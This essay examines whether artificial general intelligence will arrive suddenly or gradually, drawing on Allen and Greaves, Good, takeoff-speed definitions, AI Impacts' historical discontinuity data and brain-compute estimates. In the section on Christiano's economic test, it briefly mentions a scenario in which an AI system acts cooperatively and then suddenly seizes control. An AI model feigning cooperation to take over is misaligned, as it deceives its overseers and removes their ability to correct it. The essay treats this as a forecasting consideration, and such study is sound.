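# The case against a sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence: computational and design obstacles

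## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. People who study its prospects disagree about when it will come, and also about whether it will come all at once or by degrees. A common position on the manner of its arrival is that AGI cannot appear overnight, because computers are too limited and too many problems of design remain open. As an argument this has three premises and a conclusion:

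1. AGI requires solutions to several computational and design problems that researchers have not yet solved.
2. Each of these problems takes long research.
3. Partial solutions yield visible partial progress, so AI gets noticeably better as the research advances.
4. Therefore AGI will not arrive suddenly.

Premises 1 and 2 alone support only a claim about when AGI will arrive, not how suddenly. A bridge may take ten years to build and still carry no traffic until workers fit the last span, when it can carry all of its traffic at once. Premise 3 rules out this kind of sudden change for AI, so the conclusion depends mostly on that premise.

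Critics dispute every step of the argument. Some reply to premise 1 that the known methods need only more computing power. Others object to premise 2 because they expect AI systems to do the research themselves, much faster than people could. The usual objection to premise 3 is that one missing idea might make many half-useful abilities work together at once. A critic could also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion, since "suddenly" has several meanings and the premises exclude only some of them.

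### The complexity brake and the intelligence explosion

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave an early version of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 MIT Technology Review article. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated from exponential growth in computing to predict that machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence combined by around 2045. Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware would not be enough without far more capable software, and they thought writing that software would take a scientific understanding of cognition that nobody had (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015).

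Allen and Greaves introduced the complexity brake, the idea that a natural system gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. They need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to revise their existing knowledge more often. Allen and Greaves expected the same brake to slow anyone who tried to build intelligence without copying the brain. They observed that children acquire general knowledge first and add specific knowledge later, whereas AI researchers had been building systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and then trying to combine them. Success by that route would take "many more discoveries, some new Nobel-quality theories" and probably new research approaches. They believed people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

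*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds the argument weak because it lacks measurements. Slow progress over a long distance does not show that AI will miss a particular date unless someone measures both the speed and the distance. That objection is fair, but a more serious problem with using Allen and Greaves's article against a sudden arrival is that it concerns when AGI will arrive rather than how suddenly. AGI could be delayed until 2100 and still arrive suddenly then. Allen and Greaves even described basic science as irregular, with no reliable exponential curve, and irregular discovery looks more like a series of jumps than the steady improvement in premise 3.

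The classic statement of the opposing view is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In another passage, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

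Good was wrong about the date, but the reasoning is harder to dismiss. Good in effect accepted premise 1, holding that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and still expected an explosion once the first machine existed. The gap in the reasoning is the step from "better machines" to an explosion. A machine that designs a slightly better successor sets off runaway growth only if the added difficulty of the next improvement does not cancel the gain. The complexity brake is in effect the claim that the added difficulty does cancel it. Good therefore disagrees with Allen and Greaves, who wrote almost half a century later, about how fast the difficulty of improving AI rises compared with the ability of whoever or whatever is improving it.

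### How developers make a current model

Allen and Greaves wrote before the rise of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers built without first completing a theory of cognition. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text. At each point the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. Researchers track progress in this stage by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better predictions.

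In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting words is a special skill, although it seems a narrow one. In his view, a model cannot do it well without learning a lot about the world as well as grammar. If so, pretraining supplies broad knowledge first and leaves specialisation for later. Allen and Greaves said that children learn in this order but that AI researchers had not worked this way.

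Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) credits reinforcement learning from human feedback with making conversational systems like ChatGPT possible. The basic training method has stayed the same since. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model of that name, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) among the model's ingredients.

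A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever a user puts into a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Such models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills from experience after training without losing old ones.

After training a model, developers can still improve its answers by letting it calculate for longer before it responds, usually by having it write out intermediate steps. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into AI, therefore matters both when developers train a model and when people use it.

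Fixed weights also make copying trivial, and Genewein and colleagues list lossless replication among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Educating one human specialist takes decades, but a company that finishes one capable model can run as many copies as its computers allow, more or less at once. The supply of the model's labour could therefore grow suddenly even if the research that produced the model was slow.

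### Three definitions of AGI

Whether AGI arrives suddenly, or has already arrived, depends partly on its definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a slightly weaker definition that requires only human-level performance. Restricting either definition to cognitive work excludes plumbing and most of nursing.

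Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that outperform humans at every task. Small changes in wording can shift forecasts considerably. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for HLMI was 69 years earlier than the median date for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation.

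Google DeepMind researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold for AGI. Meredith Morris and colleagues there proposed five levels, and Genewein and colleagues place AGI proper at the level labelled "Competent", which they describe as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first system to reach this level will be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

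A system that just matches the median adult on most cognitive tasks is AGI by DeepMind's standard. It may well fall short of the standard in OpenAI's charter, because employers pay specialists to read X-rays or draft contracts, and the system would have to outperform those specialists. A system that did so across most of the economy would satisfy the charter, but it would not qualify as HLMI as long as people remained better at any task, such as rewiring an old house.

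Real systems are just as hard to classify. Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, judging by generality. Joscha Bach, a researcher who helped pioneer the term, still doesn't apply it to today's models because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials gave no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work.

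A dated announcement that AGI has arrived is not evidence that it arrived suddenly, whichever definition the announcer has in mind. Gradual progress also crosses a threshold at a particular moment, just as a steadily growing child passes one metre on a definite day.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

The most technical meaning of "sudden" is a discontinuity, a jump above the earlier trend in some measure of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of the jump as the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. If test scores have risen by 4 points a year and the next system scores 40 points above the last one, that is ten years of progress in one step. The result depends on a judgement about how to extend the old trend. Suppose a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 in successive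 years. The last figure is unremarkable if we expect doubling, but it represents two years of progress in one if we project the previous yearly gain of 4.

A fast takeoff is different from a sudden arrival. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, or to its effects on the economy. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes the speed of this transition from AI timelines, which are about how long it will be until advanced AI exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

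Takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the model, compares this to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but you still would not want to ski down. Three years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it is very little time for a school system or a legislature.

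Other people mean a single decisive event, after which one actor controls what happens next. The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, which Amadori and colleagues explain as superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others militarily and economically. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

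The value of a developer's lead depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has roughly three times as much as its rival, which is useful but far from a monopoly. If growth sped up to a thousandfold a year, the same lead would give it about thirty times as much. Growth is continuous in both cases. Genewein and colleagues doubt that there will be a single transformative step, and think a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be a more accurate description.

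Lastly, public surprise depends on what people have noticed. ChatGPT astonished many people in November 2022, although OpenAI had been offering outside developers access to its language models since 2020. People can also miss a large change if it comes slowly enough for them to get used to each step. AGI could therefore surprise nearly everyone even if it developed entirely gradually, and unsolved research problems, however many, would not prevent that.

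The argument from obstacles is strongest against a discontinuity. It counts against a fast takeoff only if serious obstacles remain after AI reaches the human level, and Good doubted that they would. It counts against a decisive event only to the extent that the obstacles keep growth slow.

### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed in 2018 to define one by the growth of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", as AI Impacts quotes him, before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

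Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only in a relative sense, and it would be an economic upheaval by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. World output currently grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so it takes more than two decades to double.

AI Impacts checked estimates of world output since prehistory for exceptions to the rule and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, probably having never before doubled within 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. All growth since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow.

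Anyone can check the test afterwards, but its weakness is that output and technology can change at different rates. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might improve steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Output would then change abruptly even though the technology had improved gradually.

A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works out roughly when this happens, on the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1, and let AI output, *a*, multiply by a factor *g* every year. The first one-year doubling begins when

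1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

In the four years before that moment, total output grows from about 1 to 1 + *a*. This is a doubling only if *a* is about 1 or more, which requires *g* to be about 3 or less. If AI output triples each year, the takeoff just qualifies as slow, provided human output also grows a little. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output has then grown by only about 12 percent over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew by the same factor every year.

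So the test is better at detecting how quickly AI takes over production than whether technical progress was smooth. It also would not detect an AI system seizing control before it has had much effect on the economy. Amadori and colleagues include a version of that scenario, in which a system acts cooperatively and then suddenly takes over, among the routes by which some experts expect humanity to lose control.

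### Timeline and suddenness

A timeline is the date by which someone expects AGI, regardless of how it arrives. An early or late arrival could be either sudden or gradual, and people have defended all four combinations.

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | People at OpenAI, who have seen this as the safest path | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| **Late** | Robin Hanson | I. J. Good, judged from 1965 |

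The view at OpenAI is partly a preference. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest case for it, and its writers found the case better than they had expected. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and took seriously the possibility of a rapid intelligence explosion after it.

The economist Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural or industrial ones, in which various people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention providing a starting point for others. Good's place in the table is the least certain, because he allowed up to thirty-five years for the ultraintelligent machine, a long wait by the standards of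 current forecasts, but expected an explosion once it existed. Allen and Greaves belong in the bottom row, but their complexity brake does not determine which column.

The two questions are logically independent, but evidence about one bears on the other, at least for anyone who uses Christiano's test. Suppose AGI doubles world output in the single year 2031. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must first double over some four-year period. With growth near 3 percent in 2026, that period would have to begin almost immediately, with growth averaging 19 percent a year. On that test, the top left cell of the table is nearly empty. If "gradual" means only the absence of a discontinuity, the cell is easy to fill, since AI could reach the human level within a few years by staying on a steep trend.

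## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

The history of other technologies gives a way to estimate the chance of a sudden arrival without first settling how intelligence works. In an essay first published in 2018, AI Impacts argued that the base rate of large jumps, meaning how often they happen across all technologies, is "extremely low", so nobody should expect one near AGI unless AGI differs from other technologies in some relevant way. AI Impacts found none of the reasons people give for treating AGI as an exception convincing, but called the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

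At that point the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend. By 2020 it had found many more, so it is now hard to defend calling the frequency of such jumps "extremely low".

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change. Some came from people answering the offer of a bounty, others from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For the cases they pursued, the researchers did the following:

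1. They chose a specific measure with usable data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day.
2. They judged whether past progress looked linear or exponential, and worked out its average rate.
3. They divided each new improvement by that rate, which gives its size in years of earlier progress.
4. They subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.
5. They judged whether the result was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. If so, they called the jump robust.

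A jump of at least ten years ahead of trend counts as substantial, and a jump of at least a hundred years counts as large. Some unevenness below those thresholds is normal. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) even proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait.

One example is superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did so rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, this 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years. Because it took only one year, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the jump as 140 years ahead of the trend.

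Estimates of smaller jumps can change when they are re-examined, as happened with computer chess. The 2018 essay gave it as an example, with a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later put the jump at four years and dated it to 2008. Part of the jump came from a change in testing, because the Swedish association that ranks chess programs had introduced a faster computer at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared. Either figure is too small to count as a substantial jump.

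### Ten events and 88 jumps

Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported ten events. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), lists 88 jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend, 39 of them of more than a century. These larger figures include jumps from short or noisy trends, where a surprising new point means little. Only 20 of the 88 are robust, and 14 are both robust and large.

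Those 14 come from ten events because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt accounts for three because AI Impacts tracked the height of structures in three slightly different ways. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic counts twice, once for passengers and once for military payloads. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the article and 38 in its summary, and the main page has 38.

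Most of the ten events happened in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Besides the pyramid, the flight and the superconductor, the other seven are the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

### What caused them

The transatlantic flight of 1919 put the speed of crossing the ocean about 350 years ahead of its trend, although aeroplanes had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic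 record, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, all of that improvement showed up in the record at once. Grace found the same pattern in the intercontinental missile, and pointed out that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have forecast that jump.

The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons had a different cause. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. The best rating rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to 1.85 in 1942, or one doubling roughly every six hundred years. The first nuclear weapons rated about 4,500, more than eleven doublings higher, so AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the vastly greater energy that nuclear reactions release compared with chemical ones.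 It does not attribute it to the chain reaction, which starts abruptly once there is enough fissile material in one place and which people often associate with the jump. Grace (2015) makes the same distinction in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* because writers on AI have used the chain reaction as an analogy for rapid progress, an analogy that the history of explosives does not support.

Nuclear weapons also did not clearly jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements.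 Progress was still fast in this case. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and about a tenth as much by 1950.

The *Great Eastern* is an exception. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly, as far as Grace could tell, because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building such a large ship was a good idea. It lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. The jump was equal to about 400 years of progress if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if they were following the steeper curve that Royal Navy ships seem to fit.

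### What the count implies for AGI

AI Impacts looked for abrupt cases, so its figures are probably too high for technology in general, and the group calls them a loose upper bound. However, the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, which is too many to dismiss the possibility of such jumps. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

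How common they are depends on what we divide by:

| Way of counting large, robust jumps | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

I would not use either figure for AGI. The yearly rate implies about a 1 percent chance of a jump per decade, but it includes long periods in which hardly anything changed. The 32 percent figure covers a technology's whole recorded history, but the question is about one point in that history.

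The share of progress made in jumps fits the question better, because if AGI is a certain level of ability, it would arrive suddenly if AI passed that level during a jump. Past technologies made about a seventh of their progress in large jumps, which is again probably an overestimate given how AI Impacts chose its cases. Jumps were also less common in measures closer to a product's purpose. Six of these, such as cotton ginned per day, had two jumps between them, neither large, while sixteen measures of product features, such as the size of ships, had 73 of the 88. This favours a gradual arrival, since the ability to do economically valuable work is more like a measure of purpose than a measure of features, although six measures is a small sample.

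AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which weakens the case for a gradual arrival. Ten years of progress may be modest in a slow field, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress arriving at once would be a thousandfold increase, yet AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about smaller jumps that could still transform AI.

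AI Impacts also subtracts waiting time when it measures jumps. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day, AI Impacts records no jump. An unsolved design problem could hold up AI in the same way, and its solution would feel sudden.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had big jumps, including aviation, printing, aluminium and radar. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve, or 4 of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

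The sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much weaker. For example, petroleum counts as a jump because the industry took off around 1850, but a new product can spread quickly without any sudden improvement in heating or lighting. Sempere posted the full table in response to *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the transcript of a debate between Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and seven others. Another reader objected there that the rate covers a technology's entire development, so the chance of a jump right around AGI should start much lower.

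Rob Bensinger, who took part in the debate, doubts that such rates are very informative. Most shops don't sell books, but that fact is irrelevant to a customer already standing in a bookshop. In the same way, Bensinger argues, once we know we are dealing with something like a new human mind, "the base rate just goes out the window". He thinks the question then depends on how minds work, and he points out that human intelligence has already taken over the world once.

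Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that people need a starting estimate when they lack details, and put it at about 5 percent. If someone claims that a stranger has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, we should think it unlikely until we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. "Totally new physics" would be that kind of detail for a bomb. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, and expected AGI to be roughly a larger version of what we have now.

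Developers have kept the same basic training method since ChatGPT, which so far favours Shah. But the base rate is hard to combine with premise 1. The more AGI depends on design ideas that nobody has had yet, the less it resembles a larger version of current AI, which weakens Shah's reason for staying near 5 percent.

### Reasons for treating AGI as an exception

AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* explains that Grace began collecting arguments for a jump near AGI because years of debate had changed few minds. Some of the arguments concern a single simple algorithm, uneven skills, or AI that speeds up its own development. The others draw on human evolution, brain size, cheap copying and the way new technologies begin.

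One argument for a sudden jump is that humans are far more successful than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them. Intelligence may therefore become much more useful near the human level, and the same may happen with AI. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for science or engineering, and that early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives on that measure. If evolution had selected for human skills all along, animals with chimp-sized brains might have had humanlike but somewhat weaker abilities. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared inventions rather than individual intelligence.

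In the debate with Bensinger and Shah, Jaan Tallinn summarized the two sides. One thinks evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, and the other thinks brains merely became good enough for culture to accumulate, which eventually made spaceships possible. AI Impacts would take the first view more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at mental tasks that evolution had been selecting for. But the cultural explanation does not rule out a sudden jump, because human culture already exists for AI to learn from. A reader of *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggested that a model might improve very quickly once it could tell the useful parts of that culture from the rest.

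Human brains are larger than those of other apes, and brain size also correlates with intelligence among humans. If modest differences in size produce large differences in ability, adding hardware to a capable AI system might also produce a large gain in ability. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability, so a jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly. Better figures on how brain size relates to particular skills could change this conclusion. So could a new algorithm that made far better use of existing hardware, but then the algorithm would be the source of the jump.

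One argument for a sudden jump is that the owner of the first AGI system could soon run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it causes no jump because it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but AI Impacts does not see how it could cause one, and would reconsider only if there were some other large discontinuity. A related argument is that anyone with enough computing power to find and train an AGI would also have enough to run vast numbers of them. AI Impacts gives much the same answer.

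This reply works only if the previous systems were nearly as useful as the new one. An employer may get little from a system that needs constant checking and a great deal from a slightly better one that can work alone. Copying the better system would then turn a small technical improvement into a large change in the supply of labour. The reply therefore assumes premise 3, that partial solutions bring visible partial progress, and cannot support it.

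The first example of a new technology can already score well on some measure. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AGI might likewise start with a high score on something important. AI Impacts answers that for any important goal, there is nearly always a broader measure on which people were already making progress. An AGI that could transform the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long been improving, and such jumps are rare. A single counterexample would weaken this reply, as would evidence that technologies that eventually become very valuable tend to start with high scores. Nuclear weapons come closest to a counterexample, but they started high on explosive power per weight, and it isn't clear that they did on value for money.

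A variation on this argument treats human ability itself as the threshold. Machines slightly worse than people might be worth little and machines slightly better worth a great deal, because people do nearly all the work at present. AI Impacts objects that people differ widely in skill and that jobs consist of many tasks, so machines would overtake different people at different tasks and times. AI Impacts would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow on some mental ability that matters everywhere. The range was wide in chess, where programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beating the best players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Programs could cross the human range much faster in other skills.

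## Hardware, energy and data as limits

The simplest version of premise 1 is that computers are not yet powerful enough for AGI. Recent evidence makes it doubtful that this is the main obstacle. If it were, AGI would be fairly easy to forecast, because computing power grows at a measurable rate. It would also probably arrive gradually, since companies take years to add data centres.

### How much calculation the brain does

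The brain is the only known system with general human abilities, so researchers have used it to estimate how much computation those abilities require. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second are more likely than not enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10²¹ operations per second are needed below 10 percent.

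The estimate comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little.

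Other methods give less consistent answers. Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. An old estimate of the retina's work implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, while recent neural-network models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Physics also limits how much the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations per second.

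All these figures are estimates of what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares making them to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

### Thirty years of thinking and one training run

A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would do about 10²⁴ in thirty years, which is about 10⁹ seconds. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model trained with close to 10²⁶ operations would have used about a hundred times as many as the brain of a thirty-year-old.

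A LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and considered 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. That would hardly change the comparison, which depends much more on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Compared with a training run of 10²⁶ |
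|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 times smaller |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times smaller |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | about equal |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 10,000 times larger |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers already use more computation to train a model than a person's whole education takes. This comparison alone doesn't show that the model's remaining shortcomings come from how it uses that computation, because it leaves out whatever computation evolution in effect did to design the newborn's brain. Readers of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about how much this omission matters. One argued that the genome is tiny compared with the information in the brain's synapses, so nearly all of that information must come from experience. Another thought the brain at birth was more like a pretrained network.

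Even a decisive answer to how much computing power it takes to match the human brain would show only that the hardware suffices. Carlsmith warned that the right software "may be very hard to create", and in 2020 a supercomputer costing about a billion dollars could already perform about 400 times as many operations per second as his central estimate.

### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to turn such numbers into a date. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" weighted several guesses at the computation needed to train AGI, some based on the human brain and one on all the brains in evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guesses as an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by around 2050,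 and 80 percent by 2100. Her conservative estimate for 2036 was 2 percent, and her aggressive estimate was 45 percent.

Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing but underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two and a half years, an improvement of about 30 percent a year. The actual improvement was about 200 percent a year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

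Twelve powers of ten, roughly the range the anchors spanned, take about 22 years to cross at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

Cotra based her figure largely on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow tests would overstate progress towards AGI. Later research found that such tests understate it, because an easy old task has less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier. She had said that this was the part of the model she had studied least.

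Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that some new approach would make the whole calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by 2026. The anchors were a forecast about hardware, which progressed much as Cotra expected, but she underestimated how fast people would improve the methods. This also counts against premise 2, at least for design problems that can be solved through many small improvements.

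### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual factors to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on computing, and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

If effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, it takes ln 1000 / ln *g* years to grow a thousandfold:

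| What keeps improving | Yearly factor | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25 | 2.9 |
| Hardware and investment | 3.75 | 5.2 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Algorithms alone | 3 | 6.3 |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 | 17 |

If investors stopped increasing their spending, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take less than two years longer. Growth would be slow by the standards of the debate only if algorithms also stopped improving. However, a thousandfold gain in effective compute does not necessarily mean a thousandfold gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

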